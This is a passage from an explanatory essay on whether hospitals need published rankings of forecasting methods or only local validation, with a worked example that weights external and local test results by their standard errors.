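None of these guidelines makes two results comparable. A checklist specifies what to describe, so a team can complete every item and still use a weak baseline or a two-week test. Two studies with a low risk of bias can also have different AUROCs simply because their patients differ. The guidelines mainly help readers find out what each team did, which was often impossible for the 28 mortality studies that Johnson and colleagues tried to reconstruct.

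### Does a hospital need a ranking at all?

A hospital manager wants to know which forecast will work at one hospital next year, and could object that even a fair comparison can't settle that if it only gives an average over other hospitals. Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that repeated local validation should replace external validation for medical AI. Van Calster and colleagues also argued that year that accuracy varies so much between places and over time that no prediction model is ever permanently validated.

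The COVID-19 forecasts support this view. Only the Hub's combined forecast beat the baseline in every location. Even the best individual model, with an overall score of 0.63, did not. The combined forecast's score ranged from 0.4 in New York to 0.9 in Vermont.

Local testing is certainly necessary, but it has trouble separating good methods from lucky ones. Take a ninth hospital that is choosing between methods A and B from the example above. The other eight hospitals suggest that A's error will be 4% lower, with a standard error of 6.4% for any one new hospital. In a 90-day local test, A's error is 3% higher than B's, with a standard error of 5%. Weighting each result by the inverse of its squared standard error gives

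(−4 / 6.4² + 3 / 5²) / (1 / 6.4² + 1 / 5²) ≈ 0.3

so A is now expected to be about 0.3% worse, which is practically a tie. If the local result were the same after a full year, its standard error would be about 2.5%, and the combined estimate would be 2% worse. The hospital should gradually give its own data more weight, but in the first few months the other hospitals' results are worth nearly as much.

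A ranking also helps a hospital decide which methods to test. Few hospitals have the staff to try 20 methods, and with only a few months of data, the method that came first would probably have done so by luck. Whitt and Zhang expected their conclusions about methods to be useful elsewhere, but not the numbers they had estimated in Haifa. The later study in Tampere partly supports this, because ARIMAX with much the same inputs, fitted to local data, was also the most accurate method there.

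Local tests can have all the same flaws as published ones. A hospital that tests a product over two quiet weeks, or against last year's average, may buy one that forecasts no better than a spreadsheet. If the hospital uses the shared definition, baselines and test design, its test will be more reliable, and publishing the result will add another hospital to the comparison.
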